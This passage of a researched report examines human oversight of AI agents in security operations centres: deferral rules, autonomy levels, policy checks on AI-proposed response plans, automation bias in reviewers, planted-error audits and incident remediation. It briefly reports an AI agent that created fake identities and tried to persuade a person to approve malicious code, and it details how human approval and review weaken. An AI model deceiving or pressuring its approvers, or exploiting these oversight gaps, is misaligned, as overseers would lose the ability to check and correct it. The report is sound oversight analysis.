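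In tests with teams of nine simulated fraud analysts, DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. The gain with real analysts could be larger or smaller, depending on how predictable their mistakes are.

Alves and colleagues also advise against training the classifier and the deferral rule together. A jointly trained classifier can be inaccurate on the cases it would normally hand over to people. If half the team is off sick, the classifier has to decide those cases itself. With DeCCaF, the company can enter each day's staffing without retraining anything.

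People's accuracy also changes during a shift. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) point out that most earlier methods treat accuracy as fixed, and propose a system that uses each person's recent results. In the review rule above, if a tired analyst's $r$ falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the threshold rises from 0.0005 to 0.0008, so the SOC should give that analyst fewer borderline dismissals to review.

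A security operations center (SOC) often can't supply the feedback that these methods need. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) describes a method that handles changing staff and only needs to be told whether the chosen decision-maker was right. For dismissed alerts, even that feedback would have to come from random reviews and planted attacks.

### Approving every action

The most cautious policy is to have a person approve every action the system proposes. If a tool proposes 300 actions a day and each takes four minutes to check properly, the SOC must spend 20 hours a day on approvals. People under that pressure are likely to spend less time on each check. Eric Brandwine of Amazon Security argues that this kind of oversight fails quickly because people stop paying attention, according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans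 stop paying attention*. Approvers can also be targets. TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep* mentions an AI agent that created fake identities and tried, unsuccessfully, to persuade a person to approve malicious code.

Even attentive approvers will reject some correct actions. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a system in which analysts review alerts that software has flagged. The simulated analysts recognised 90% of the attacks they reviewed and wrongly approved 5% of the false alarms. The system acted automatically on any flagged alert that nobody reviewed.

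| Share of flagged alerts reviewed | Attacks detected | Harmless events acted on |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 97.1% | 12.6% |
| 25% | 95.9% | 10.9% |
| 100% | 88.5% | 0.7% |

In a simulation with hypothetical detectors and accuracy figures, full human review nearly eliminated false alarms but lost almost a tenth of the attacks, because reviewers could only veto alerts. Reviewing the alerts a system dismisses can only add detections, so the simulation is not evidence against that kind of review.

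Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that the best share of alerts to review lies somewhere between none and all, but their formulas don't support this. Detections and false alarms both change linearly as the share grows, so if each error and each review has a fixed cost, the cheapest policy is to review either none or all. Per 10,000 events, going from no review to full review would miss about 20 more attacks and avoid about 1,330 false alarms. Full review would therefore be worthwhile only if a missed attack cost less than about 67 times as much as a false alarm, before counting the analysts' time. Reviewing only some alerts makes sense when the SOC can choose which ones, but the simulation picked them at random.

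### Levels of authority

A SOC can instead require approval only for actions where a mistake would be serious and hard to undo. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) provides a table with a row for each security workflow. Each row records how independently the AI may act, who is accountable for it, where a person can step in, what harm remains possible, and what would reopen the decision. The guide cites a survey in which 41% of organisations used generative AI for security under strict policy, while 39% used it informally with no policy.

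Zeltser defines five levels of autonomy, adapted from those for self-driving cars. The examples here are invented.

| Level | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | A person does all the work | Shut down a factory's control system |
| Advisory | The AI recommends and a person acts | Restore a server after an attack |
| Supervised | The AI acts after a person approves | Isolate a payroll server |
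| Conditional | The AI acts within limits and a person handles exceptions | Isolate up to five laptops an hour |
| Independent | The AI acts and a person audits afterwards | Search the logs |

The matrix sets levels separately for reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting, so one agent can have several. Zeltser's summary for the training organisation SANS gives the example of an agent that removes phishing emails. It can read every mailbox on its own, but a person approves each deletion. If the agent moves messages to a recoverable quarantine instead of deleting them, it can handle routine removals alone.

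The containment rule explains why this works. Suppose that leaving a phishing email in place until someone reviews it costs $500, and that permanently deleting a legitimate one costs $1,000. The agent should delete an email only if $p$, the probability that it is phishing, exceeds 67%. If quarantining a legitimate email costs $20, the threshold for quarantining is 4%.

Limits on the number of actions matter as much as reversibility. Isolating one laptop is easy to undo, but isolating 500 in a morning could shut down the company. The levels also don't depend on $p$, so an agent has to wait just as long when a server is almost certainly compromised as when the evidence is weak. A SOC could let the agent act without waiting when $p$ is above a tested threshold, provided that the system notifies someone at once.

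Under Zeltser's scheme, an agent earns autonomy through its record and keeps it only until a set date. A significant change to the model is a reason to reconsider that autonomy. The SOC should also decide in advance what would make it withdraw autonomy, such as the agent removing two legitimate emails in a quarter. That limit should be a share of all removals, because two mistakes in 50 are much worse than two in 10,000. Someone also has to notice the mistakes, and employees may never miss an email they didn't know they had been sent.

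The names of levels are not standard. *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* (Huang, 2025) summarises a four-scope scheme from Amazon's cloud division. Its "supervised" scope lets an AI system run autonomously once a person has started it. Elastic's Supervised mode also allows some actions without approval, while Zeltser's Supervised level requires approval. A contract that promises "supervised" operation should therefore state whether a person approves each action before it takes effect.

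### Checking proposed actions against written policy

Rules about authority need enforcement, and putting them in the model's prompt isn't enough. Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues (2026), in *SOCpilot*, gave two language models 200 real incidents from a SOC in the financial sector. The models proposed response plans from a list of five actions, such as collecting evidence, isolating a machine or restoring it. They couldn't carry out the plans. Ordinary software with no language model then checked each plan against three kinds of rule:

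- A mandatory rule requires an action in certain circumstances. If the action is missing, the software inserts it.
- An ordering rule requires one action before another, such as collecting evidence before restoring a machine. The software inserts the missing step.
- An approval rule bars an action unless there is evidence of approval. The software removes the action.

For example, if a plan contains only "restore the machine", the software adds a step to collect evidence and removes the unapproved restoration. It logs both changes with the rule that caused them.

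The researchers ran each model with and without the written rules in its prompt. The table gives the share of plans that broke at least one rule before any correction.

| Model | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 47% |

The same text slightly improved one model's compliance and made the other's far worse. Claude may have taken "requires approval" as a reason to put the action before the analyst, who could then approve it. The study didn't test this explanation, but it offers a setting that sends such actions to a person instead of removing them. That would usually be safer, because silently removing a needed isolation action could leave an attacker connected.

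The software removed 466 unapproved actions (431 restorations and 35 isolations). Barbieri and colleagues report that the removals didn't reduce the plans' coverage of what human analysts had done, and that none of the analysts' own 200 plans broke a rule. Both results seem to follow largely from the method. The researchers inferred approvals from the analysts' recorded tasks, not from approval logs. The removed actions also match, in number and kind, the restorations and isolations that the models proposed but the analysts had not taken, so removing them couldn't reduce the overlap with the analysts' plans.

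Only the approval rules applied in these incidents, so the main test provides no evidence about the mandatory and ordering rules. The software also can't determine whether an alert is a real attack. It can reliably stop an agent from restoring a server without approval, but it would allow a plan that isolates the wrong laptop if the agent had the authority to isolate it.

### Reviewing actions afterwards

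Another policy is to let the system act and have people supervise it afterwards. ASIS International's *The Authority Gap* argues that people should audit the rules and safeguards that govern AI agents instead of individual transactions. It reasons that analysts would miss a subtle error in a long log because they rely too much on automated suggestions. That is a good argument against having people read everything, but auditors also need to check a sample of individual decisions to find out how often an agent applies the rules badly.

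Later review works best when somebody can still undo the action. An analyst can reconnect a wrongly isolated laptop at the end of the day but can't recall an email that the system sent to a customer. For alerts on important machines, dismissal belongs with the actions that are hard to undo. A SOC might list it as easy to reverse and let the agent act alone, because reopening an alert takes one click. But the damage from a missed attack continues until someone finds it, and a weekly review could leave the attacker undetected for a week.

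### The argument about speed

Many vendors and security executives argue that human approval is already too slow. IT Brew's *Will humans always be in the loop?* (2026) reports that Francis deSouza of Google Cloud made this argument about attacks by AI agents at the RSAC security conference in March 2026. *Humans Can't Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn't Try* (Witts, 2026) reports the claim that a breach can now take as little as thirty seconds. PayPal's security chief said the company had removed people from some high-confidence uses. Curt Aubley, who runs Sevii, a company that sells autonomous defence, calls in SC Media for defences that respond "without a human in the loop".

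MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) disputes that AI has made attacks this fast and that only AI can stop them. Its author stopped WannaCry, a program that spread itself to millions of systems in 2017, long before today's language models. He argues that defences against even the fastest attacks are not particularly new and don't require AI. The supercomputing centre's router supports his argument about defences, since it was blocking addresses automatically in 2020.

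Faster attacks strengthen the case for acting first. If the same half-hour delay costs $300,000 instead of $30,000, the containment threshold falls from 6% to 0.7% for the laptop and from 87% to 40% for the server. The system should then isolate the server on much weaker evidence, but it still needs a reasonable estimate of $p$. Limiting how far an intruder can spread through the network would reduce the cost of delay and raise the thresholds again. Attack speed is not a reason to dismiss alerts automatically, because closing an alert faster doesn't stop an attacker.

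Other executives at the conference were more hesitant. David Boda of Nationwide Building Society said he wouldn't let an agent lead his defence today, though he might in future. Erez Yalon of the security company Checkmarx thought many organisations were not mature enough to remove people.

Randall Degges of Snyk, another security company, told IT Brew that a SOC can settle the question by logging the AI's decisions and having a person judge whether they would have made the same ones. As agreement approaches 100%, people become confident enough to let the AI decide. This method is sensible for containment if the reviewer hasn't seen the AI's decision and the SOC scores each kind of action separately. It would be dangerous for triage as a whole, because even a tool that dismisses every alert would score close to 100%.

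## Does human review make the decisions better?

Handing a decision to a person helps only if the person decides better than the system would have alone. Automation bias makes that harder, because a reviewer usually sees the system's verdict before forming a view.

### Microsoft's randomised trial

The most direct evidence in security comes from Microsoft, which sells the tool that was tested. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), written by a Microsoft employee, tested the company's phishing agent with 167 professional analysts from outside Microsoft.

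Each analyst classified 25 emails as malicious or not, using screenshots, message text and lists of links. The emails came from 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of them malicious according to expert graders. Bono assigned the analysts at random to three groups:

- The control group (52 analysts) saw the emails in random order and heard nothing about AI.
- The aware group (56) saw the emails that the agent had flagged first, along with its verdicts, its reasons and its approximate accuracy.
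- The blind group (59) saw the same order as the aware group, but didn't know that an agent had chosen it.

The agent had classified all 93 emails correctly, so Bono had to create some errors. He reversed the verdict on some emails and attached a plausible explanation, such as one the agent had written about a similar message. Each queue contained one harmless email marked malicious and one malicious email marked harmless. This gave the agent a precision and a recall (the share of malicious emails it flags) of 80% each, close to Microsoft's internal measurements.

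Bono calculated the headline results as if the aware group had seen only the emails that the agent hadn't closed, as analysts do with the real product. The group actually read every email.

| | Control | Aware, agent always right | Aware, agent at 80% precision and recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious emails found per minute, relative to control | 1 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| Precision | 42% | 100% | 88% |
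| Recall | 79% | 88% | 70% |
| F1 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.77 |

These figures assume that about 12% of reported emails are malicious. If 20% are malicious and the agent has the lower accuracy, the speed advantage falls to 3.1. In the headline case, Bono attributes 83% of the productivity gain to how the agent sorts the queue and 17% to its verdicts and explanations.

The speed measure makes the agent look better than it is, because the formula includes the agent's precision but not its recall. Malicious emails that the agent wrongly closes don't lower the score, so an agent that flagged only the most obvious phishing would score very well. Recall fell from 79% to 70% when the agent made errors. After adjusting for analysts' experience, Bono puts the drop at 4 points, which could be chance, and infers that the productivity gains don't reduce protection. But he had set out to check whether recall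 stayed within about 3 points, and the trial can't determine this because it can't distinguish a 4-point drop from no drop.

The aware analysts spent 53% longer on each malicious email than the control group, 2.8 minutes compared with 1.9. (The paper gives these times in seconds, but its totals only add up if they are in minutes.) The aware analysts also seem to have checked the agent's "malicious" verdicts properly. When the agent wrongly flagged a harmless email, 54% of them agreed with it, which is not significantly more than the 48% of the control group who made the same mistake unaided.

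Wrong "not malicious" verdicts had a much larger effect. Of the aware analysts, 46% (about 26 of 56) accepted them, while 17% of the control group (about 9 of 52) misjudged the same kind of email. The paper's abstract mentions that analysts didn't rubber-stamp malicious verdicts but omits this result.

Part of the gap may come from the order of the emails. The aware group always saw the disguised email after the flagged ones, when they may have been tired or expecting nothing more, while the control group could see it at any point. The blind group saw the emails in the same order as the aware group but without the verdicts, so its miss rate on the disguised emails would separate the effect of the order from that of the verdicts, but Bono doesn't report it.

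Bono concludes that analysts gain little from seeing emails that the agent has judged harmless, because they will probably agree with it. Yet they disagreed with 54% of the agent's wrong verdicts, and nobody can catch an error in an email that the agent has already closed. Reading the 20 unflagged emails in each queue took roughly 36 minutes and caught about one malicious email for every two queues, so each catch took a little over an hour. Many organisations would spend that long to catch a serious phishing attempt, though not to catch every piece of spam.

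### Net correction

An override is useful if it repairs a wrong decision and harmful if it breaks a correct one. If reviewers repair $R$ wrong decisions and break $B$ correct ones, then

$$\text{net correction} = R - B.$$

An override rate adds $R$ and $B$ together, so a good reviewer and a bad one can have the same rate. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 decisions, 40 of them wrong, and three reviewers each check all 1,000.

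| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Wrong decisions repaired | 35 | 5 | 0 |
| Correct decisions broken | 15 | 45 | 0 |
| Net correction | +20 | −40 | 0 |
| Wrong decisions afterwards | 20 | 80 | 40 |

The override rate doesn't show whether human review improves decisions. Two reviewers could each override 5% of a tool's decisions, with one halving the number of errors and the other doubling it. If the rate falls from 5% to 1%, the tool may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped reading the decisions.

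Net correction takes fairly little work to measure because only the overridden decisions need reference labels. In this example, experts would label 50 cases instead of 1,000. They would still have to label a sample of the accepted decisions to estimate how many errors the reviewers left uncorrected.

The trial's published rates are enough for a rough calculation. This table covers 100 queues, with 500 malicious emails and 2,000 harmless ones.

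| | Malicious emails missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts without the agent | 89 | 713 |
| Agent alone | 100 | 100 |
| Agent, with analysts reviewing every email | 94 | 320 |
| Agent, with analysts reviewing only flagged emails | 148 | 54 |

Small differences between the missed-email counts mean little, since the overall recall that Bono gives for the control group would put its count at about 105 instead of 89. Analysts who reviewed every email corrected 100 of the agent's errors but overturned 314 correct verdicts, a net correction of −214. If they had reviewed only the flagged emails, they would have corrected 46 errors and overturned 48 correct verdicts, leaving the total number of errors almost unchanged. However, all 48 of those overturned verdicts were for malicious emails that the agent had caught and the analysts then released.

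Reviewers can't improve the decisions of an agent that makes no errors, but they can make them worse. In Bono's best case, the agent and analysts together had an F1 of 0.93, while a perfect agent alone would have scored 1.00. Although the trial is good evidence that the agent makes analysts better, it offers little support for the idea that human review improves the agent's decisions.

The setting may have put the analysts at a disadvantage, though. They worked from saved files and couldn't search the company's own records, which they would do in a real investigation. They also earned four points for each malicious email they recognised and one for each harmless email, so it was worth flagging any email with more than a 20% chance of being malicious. That probably explains some of the false alarms.

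Net correction also weights all errors equally. In the earlier example, a reviewer who read all of Tool B's dismissals wrongly reopened about 49. If the reviewer also catches 80% of the four missed attacks, or 3.2 on average, the net correction is about −46. At the invented costs used for deferral, $50,000 for a missed attack and $400 for a false alarm, the repairs save $160,000 and the breaks cost about $20,000, excluding the reviewer's time. A SOC should therefore count repairs and breaks separately for missed attacks and false alarms, then apply its own costs.

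### Analysts in working SOCs

Practitioners share the concern about missed attacks. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026, including analysts, engineers, managers and people who test defences by attacking them. One security chief said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." Asked to rate five risks of language models, interviewees put over-reliance first in almost every interview, above hallucination.

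A few interviewees admitted they didn't always check a model's output. They blamed inexperience, time pressure, exhaustion, habit, fluent explanations, and feeling less personally responsible when a machine shares the decision. One manager expected people to skip a review once because the tool usually works, then skip it again, until the model was making most of the decisions even though no one had chosen to let it.

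These are opinions from volunteers with an interest in the subject, and the researchers themselves put over-reliance on the list. The interviews are therefore more useful for ideas about causes than for estimating how often unchecked errors occur. Some interviewees thought only experts could reliably spot a model's mistakes, but others thought models were most useful to junior staff.

Records of analysts' queries suggest more cautious use. Thurner and colleagues summarise a study in which Singh and colleagues examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts in one SOC sent to a language model over ten months. Analysts mostly wanted help understanding what they were looking at, and 31% of the queries were about what commands meant. They seldom asked the model to make a high-stakes decision. But an analyst who asks what a command does can get a wrong answer and dismiss the alert because of it, and a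 query log doesn't show how often that happens.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* comes closer by comparing an assistant's draft reports with what analysts finally filed. Two of the researchers built the assistant while working as analysts in a university SOC. Six other analysts used it on 108 tickets between April and July 2026. They reused at least part of its text on 91% of tickets, but kept its verdict on 67% and its recommended action on 69%.

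The changes went almost entirely in one direction. The published counts imply the following:

| Assistant's verdict | Tickets | Analyst agreed | Analyst filed a less serious verdict | Analyst filed a more serious verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 12 | 26 | 2 |
| Malicious | 30 | 22 | 8 | 0 |

The analysts overrode a third of the verdicts, so they don't seem to have trusted the tool blindly, but they never overturned a benign verdict. They also removed a recommended action on 34 tickets and never added one. This resembles the phishing trial, in which analysts checked verdicts of danger more carefully than verdicts of safety. All 38 benign verdicts may also have been right, but nobody can tell without independent labels.

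Some of the overrides were probably useful. Fifteen of the 26 uncertain alerts that analysts closed as benign came from one rule about a tunnelling service. The assistant flagged the traffic as unusual, but the analysts knew that students often run such services on a university network. In seven other cases, the assistant labelled an alert malicious and the analyst labelled it benign. The researchers judged one of these a clear error by the assistant and the other six matters of judgement. If any of those six was a real attack, overriding the assistant was a serious mistake.

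### Automation bias in other fields

Researchers outside security have measured how often wrong advice changes a correct answer. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with estimates from an AI system. In both sessions, they worked under time pressure on half the images.

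The AI made the experts more accurate overall. But in about 7% of the assisted assessments, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI estimate. An answer counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the level that one kind of DNA test requires. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier medical studies found rates between 6% and 11%. Some of these changes may be due to chance rather than the AI, because an expert who judges the same image two weeks apart may give estimates on different sides of 25%.

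Time pressure didn't make such reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates further from the truth. The experts also leaned towards the AI's number even when they didn't adopt it, which psychologists call anchoring. A simple model of the final estimate $F$ is

$$F = (1-w)\,I + w\,A,$$

where $I$ is the expert's own estimate, $A$ is the AI's and $w$ is the weight that the expert gives to the AI. Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate counted for nearly as much as the expert's own. If an expert would have said 30%, the AI says 10% and $w$ is 0.5, the final answer is 20%, which is on the wrong side of the threshold. A risk score displayed above an alert could pull an analyst's judgement in the same way.

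Training may reduce the problem. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Each person identified aircraft as friendly or hostile from features such as tail shape, received advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst, and could then change their answer.

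In rounds where people could check the answer themselves, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials with AI advice, and the public did so in 9.0%. Those trials include ones in which the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and knowledge of AI, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%. Cadets also changed their answers more often when they were told the AI had been extensively tested (8.5% of trials, compared with 4.6% for a less tested one). This description made little difference to the public.

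Military training may not have caused the difference. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the cadets were much better at the task in practice rounds. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That figure seems to include people who already had the right answer and had no reason to change it, so it can't be used to measure distrust of AI.

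Expertise doesn't reliably protect people from automation bias either. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviewed 37 studies in which people analysed data with AI help. Some found strong automation bias, while others found little or none. Results conflicted even among studies in which domain experts accepted or rejected a single recommendation. The results are hard to compare because many experiments used artificial tasks or participants who don't do that work. Rosbach and colleagues did find that more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI.

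The pathology study is the closest of these to security because trained people did a familiar task. But a pathologist had one image to judge, whereas an analyst who doubts a verdict can run another search. The aircraft test gave people ten seconds or less to look and measured only one form of automation bias, following wrong advice. It couldn't measure the other form, failing to act because no system has raised an alarm. Reviewing dismissals involves a mixture of the two, since the agent's dismissal amounts to advice that there is nothing to find. None of these percentages should go into a SOC's risk calculation, but they make it unsafe to assume a rate of zero.

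### Deciding before seeing the verdict

One remedy is to have reviewers record their own verdict before they see the tool's. In the phishing trial, analysts who could not see the agent's verdict caught 83% of the disguised malicious emails, while those who could see it caught 54%. A lower detection rate also makes a clean sample weaker evidence that the tool misses few attacks. If reviewers check 300 dismissals and find no missed attacks, there could still be about 185 among 10,000 dismissals at a 54% detection rate, compared with about 120 at 83%.

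Hiding the verdict also removes help that analysts need. The control group wrongly flagged 35% of the harmless emails that the agent had classified correctly, while the aware group flagged 14%. A SOC could reveal the verdict after the analyst has answered, but people may then abandon a correct answer. Everyone in the aircraft test answered first, and wrong advice still changed some of their minds. The pathologists had also given their own estimates first, two weeks earlier. Neither experiment included a group that saw the advice first, so neither measures how much answering first helps.

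If analysts give a verdict before seeing the tool's, and the record keeps both along with the final verdict, an auditor can at least count how often the tool changed an analyst's mind and check whether the changes were improvements. The SOC could also send disagreements to a second person instead of letting the first analyst defer to the tool.

Having analysts judge emails on their own and sending each disagreement with the agent to a second reviewer would take a lot of time at the trial's error rates. Suppose the agent marked 2,000 emails harmless, and 100 of them were malicious. The analysts would have disagreed with the agent on 665 of the 1,900 harmless emails and 83 of the malicious ones, so the second reviewer would have to read 748 emails to find those 83. The method therefore suits a small set of important alerts, such as those on servers that hold customer data, better than the whole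 queue.

### Planting wrong verdicts

A SOC can measure its reviewers' attention by planting known errors, as Bono did. The SOC takes a past attack that experts have confirmed, attaches a verdict dismissing it and a believable explanation, and puts the case in the review queue. This tests whether the reviewer notices the wrong verdict, whereas planting test attacks measures whether the tool recognises an attack.

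If a team catches 20 of 30 planted errors, its detection rate is 67%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 47% to 83%. This estimate is imprecise, but it would be enough to reject a claim that reviewers catch nearly everything. The SOC should also plant correct dismissals, because otherwise a reviewer who reopens every case would get a perfect score.

The explanations in planted cases need as much care as the verdicts. If they contain obvious contradictions, reviewers will learn to spot those and the score will overstate their ability. Bono made sure his borrowed explanations didn't plainly conflict with the emails. Reviewers who expect one planted error in every 25 cases will probably also look harder than they would for real errors, which may occur once in thousands of dismissals, so their score is best treated as an upper estimate of their normal performance. The extra attention is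 still useful because it also applies to the real cases in the batch.

Analysts should know that some cases are planted, but not which ones. If someone escalates a planted case, the software should reveal the test before anybody disconnects a machine. A manager who uses the results to rank individuals will need far more than 30 cases per person, and may encourage people to reopen everything.

### Workload and one-click approval

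Time pressure is an obvious cause of poor review, and the pathology experts relied more on the AI when time was short. Limiting the number of reviews per shift is a sensible response, but none of these studies tested a limit, and the right one depends on how well the SOC ranks its cases.

A hypothetical reviewer catches 80% of missed attacks when reading 90 dismissals a day and 50% when hurrying through 180. If the attacks are spread evenly over the 180, careful reading catches 40% of them and hurrying catches 50%, because the careful reviewer never reaches half the cases. If the dismissals are ranked so that 80% of the attacks fall in the first 90, careful reading catches 64% and hurrying still catches 50%. Limiting daily reviews therefore catches more attacks when the ranking is good. Cases beyond the limit should be recorded as unreviewed, because a hasty approval would count as human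 confirmation in later statistics.

The interface can lead reviewers to rush even when their workload is reasonable. With Elastic's one-click approval, agreeing takes far less work than disagreeing, so an unsure reviewer has a strong incentive to agree. A fairer design would require similar effort either way, such as by having the reviewer select the log entry that best supports the final verdict. Selecting an entry takes seconds if the evidence is good and is difficult if there isn't any.

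The SOC should also store how long each approval took. If a decision record takes two minutes to read and a reviewer approves 40 in five minutes, the reviewer can't have read most of them, and an auditor shouldn't count those approvals as checks. A long approval time doesn't prove that the reviewer read the record, because they may have stepped away with the case open.

### Evidence that is quick to check

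Longer explanations don't necessarily help. Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026), in *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*, cite a study of an explanation tool in real use. Analysts seldom opened it, and it didn't improve their accuracy. Ziadeh and Knoche describe conflicting results in other fields, including explanations that overwhelmed people with information. In the phishing trial, every wrong verdict came with a believable reason, and nearly half the analysts accepted the wrong "not malicious" verdicts.

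It seems to matter more whether a reviewer can confirm a claim without redoing the work. The assistant in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* at first reported its search results as text. Analysts distrusted these results, partly because a language model can invent one that looks the same as a real one, and one analyst repeated the searches by hand. The analysts used the assistant on only three tickets in the first four weeks.

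The researchers then had the software open each source's web page and attach a screenshot to the draft. The language model handled only text, so it couldn't have made the images. Analysts used the assistant on 105 more tickets over the next two months and kept at least some of its screenshots on 90% of them. The comparison is weak because it includes only three tickets from before the change, and other improvements followed. It also measures whether analysts accepted the output, not whether their decisions improved.

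A reviewer can use a screenshot to confirm what a source returned, but not to find a search that the agent never ran. In the invented case of the finance employee, a screenshot of the misspelt search would have accurately shown zero results. Next to each screenshot, the reviewer also needs the exact query and a short list of the usual checks for that kind of alert, with any that the agent skipped marked.

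### What happens to analysts' skills

Reviewers can only correct a tool if they know what it got wrong. One analyst told Thurner and colleagues that people would lose skills as they got used to language models, just as many have lost the ability to read paper maps, and that a SOC might eventually be unable to work without the models. This is a prediction, and the interviews did not measure anyone's skill. In the university study, one analyst said near the end that they no longer worked tickets without the assistant, which hints at dependence.

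The analysts' overrides on that university's tunnelling alerts drew on their knowledge of what students normally do, which they had presumably picked up from routine tickets. If an agent closes those tickets, new analysts will have fewer chances to learn this, and a SOC could lose the knowledge. On the invented day, Tool B leaves people with 206 of the 10,000 alerts, so they would see very little ordinary activity beyond what the tool flags as suspicious.

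A SOC can keep some routine work for people by giving each analyst a few random alerts a week without the agent's verdict. The same alerts can serve as the blind sample for estimating the error rate, so this adds little work. Adding planted attacks would show whether detection is getting worse over the years, but only a large decline would show up soon. To reliably detect a fall from 83% to 70%, the team would need roughly 160 planted attacks in each period it compares.

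## What should follow when a review finds a wrong decision?

Suppose a reviewer opens the dismissed alert about the finance employee's account and finds the forwarding rule that the agent missed. Marking the dismissal as wrong corrects the statistics, but the intruder may still be reading the employee's mail, and the agent may have misspelt the same field in other cases. The SOC should work through six steps:

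1. Reverse the action.
2. Check whether an attack is under way.
3. Search for other decisions with the same cause.
4. Correct the cause.
5. Replay past cases to test the correction.
6. Restore the tool's authority in stages.

The first two can't wait. The others may take days, and the tool may need tighter limits in the meantime.

### Reversing the decision

Reopening a dismissed alert does not stop an intruder, so in the invented case an analyst should also save the logs, end the account's open sessions, reset its password and remove the forwarding rule. The team then has to find out what mail left the company after 02:31 and whether the intruder used the account to reach others.

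If a tool wrongly isolated a machine, the first two steps should be done in the opposite order. An analyst should check the machine for an intruder before reconnecting it, because the reviewer who called the isolation unnecessary could also be wrong.

Some actions can't be undone. Windows Central's *That missing Outlook email may never have arrived* describes a faulty spam-enforcement update that made Microsoft's servers bounce legitimate mail to Outlook.com and other consumer addresses. Microsoft rolled the update back, but recipients couldn't recover messages that had never reached them. Delays can also do lasting harm. An anti-spam model held up business mail in September 2026, and Suped's *Microsoft resolves Exchange Online external email delays* (2026) notes that password resets and login codes can expire before they arrive. When a SOC reverses a decision, it should therefore also tell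 the people affected.

### Finding decisions with the same cause

One wrong decision can belong to several groups of similar ones, and the decision record determines which groups a reviewer can search for.

| Possible shared cause | Decisions to retrieve |
|---|---|
| Detection rule | Dismissals of other alerts from the same rule |
| Model or prompt version | Decisions since that version went live |
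| Missing data source | Decisions whose searches covered the outage |
| Reasoning step | Decisions with the same faulty query, stored instruction or unsupported claim |

Suppose that over 90 days the agent dismissed 1,200 alerts from the rule about unusual logins, made 80,000 decisions with the same model version, and misspelt the account field in 45 dismissals. The reviewer should start with the 45, because the misspelling is known to have caused the error. Software can rerun the corrected search for each one, and people can read the cases that now return records. If the logs for a case have expired, the SOC should record it as unresolved. The reviewer should then sample other dismissals from the same rule, in case the misspelling wasn't the only problem.

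Labels make this search easier. One step in Elastic's workflow closes an alert without a language model if the same network address had a successful, low-risk login in the past 24 hours. The step adds a tag naming the check. The published query matches the address but not the account, so one employee's login could close an alert about a colleague in the same office. If that caused a missed attack, a reviewer could use the tag to list every alert the step had closed.

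A missing data source affects decisions even after the outage ends. According to WatchGuard's *Managed Services Update on M365 Monitoring Interruption* (2026), a task that delivered Microsoft 365 data to the company's monitoring service partly failed on 24 January, and engineers took 56.5 hours to fix it. If an agent searches the past 24 hours of logs, the gap can still affect its decisions for a day after such a repair. Rechecking decisions won't find alerts that the detection rules never raised. To find those, the SOC has to recover the missing logs and run the rules on them.

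When several agents share their work, the reviewer should group cases by the first faulty step. Tsegai and colleagues cite studies of general reasoning tasks in which an early error spread through the agents' shared context. Errors can also pass between products. In September 2026, Microsoft's link checker wrongly classed Google links as malicious. Microsoft warned that this could raise alerts in two other security products, Defender and Sentinel, according to BleepingComputer. If a triage agent had escalated those alerts, the reviewer would need to correct the agent's verdicts as well as the link classification.

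### Microsoft's mail-filter errors

In April 2025, a machine-learning model in Exchange Online, Microsoft's business mail service, marked legitimate Adobe emails as spam because they resembled emails used in spam attacks. Users' clicks also triggered false warnings about malicious links. Digitpatrox's *Microsoft fixes machine learning bug flagging Adobe emails as spam* reports that Microsoft ran a procedure called "Replay Time Travel" on the affected links and changed the model's logic. Microsoft posted its final update on 24 April.

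Less than a day later, on 25 April at 09:24 UTC, a model began sending legitimate Gmail messages to junk folders. Microsoft gave the same explanation. This time it restored the previous version of the model and monitored the service to confirm recovery, according to Digitpatrox's *Microsoft fixes Exchange Online bug flagging Gmail emails as spam*. Given the timing, the Adobe correction may have caused the Gmail error, but Microsoft didn't link the two.

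The public record doesn't show how Microsoft noticed either error, or whether it moved the Gmail messages back to inboxes. The start times are also uncertain, because a copy of Microsoft's notices in Hiroshima University's *M365 Service Status (5 degradations at 2025-05-01 09:15)* (2025) puts them about 37 hours later for Adobe and 15 hours later for Gmail.

A similar incident in February 2026 is much better documented, although Microsoft traced it to an updated rule about links rather than a trained model. Its timeline comes from IsDown's *Some users' legitimate email messages may be marked as phishing and quarantined* (2026), which copies Microsoft's updates, and from Microsoft's closing notice, *EX1227432* (2026).

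| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 Feb, 00:26 | Exchange Online starts to quarantine legitimate mail |
| 5 Feb, 15:32 | Microsoft is reviewing information from support |
| 5 Feb, 17:36 | Microsoft has put affected links on an allow list and plans a test with some users |
| 6 Feb, 01:03 | Microsoft is releasing quarantined mail |
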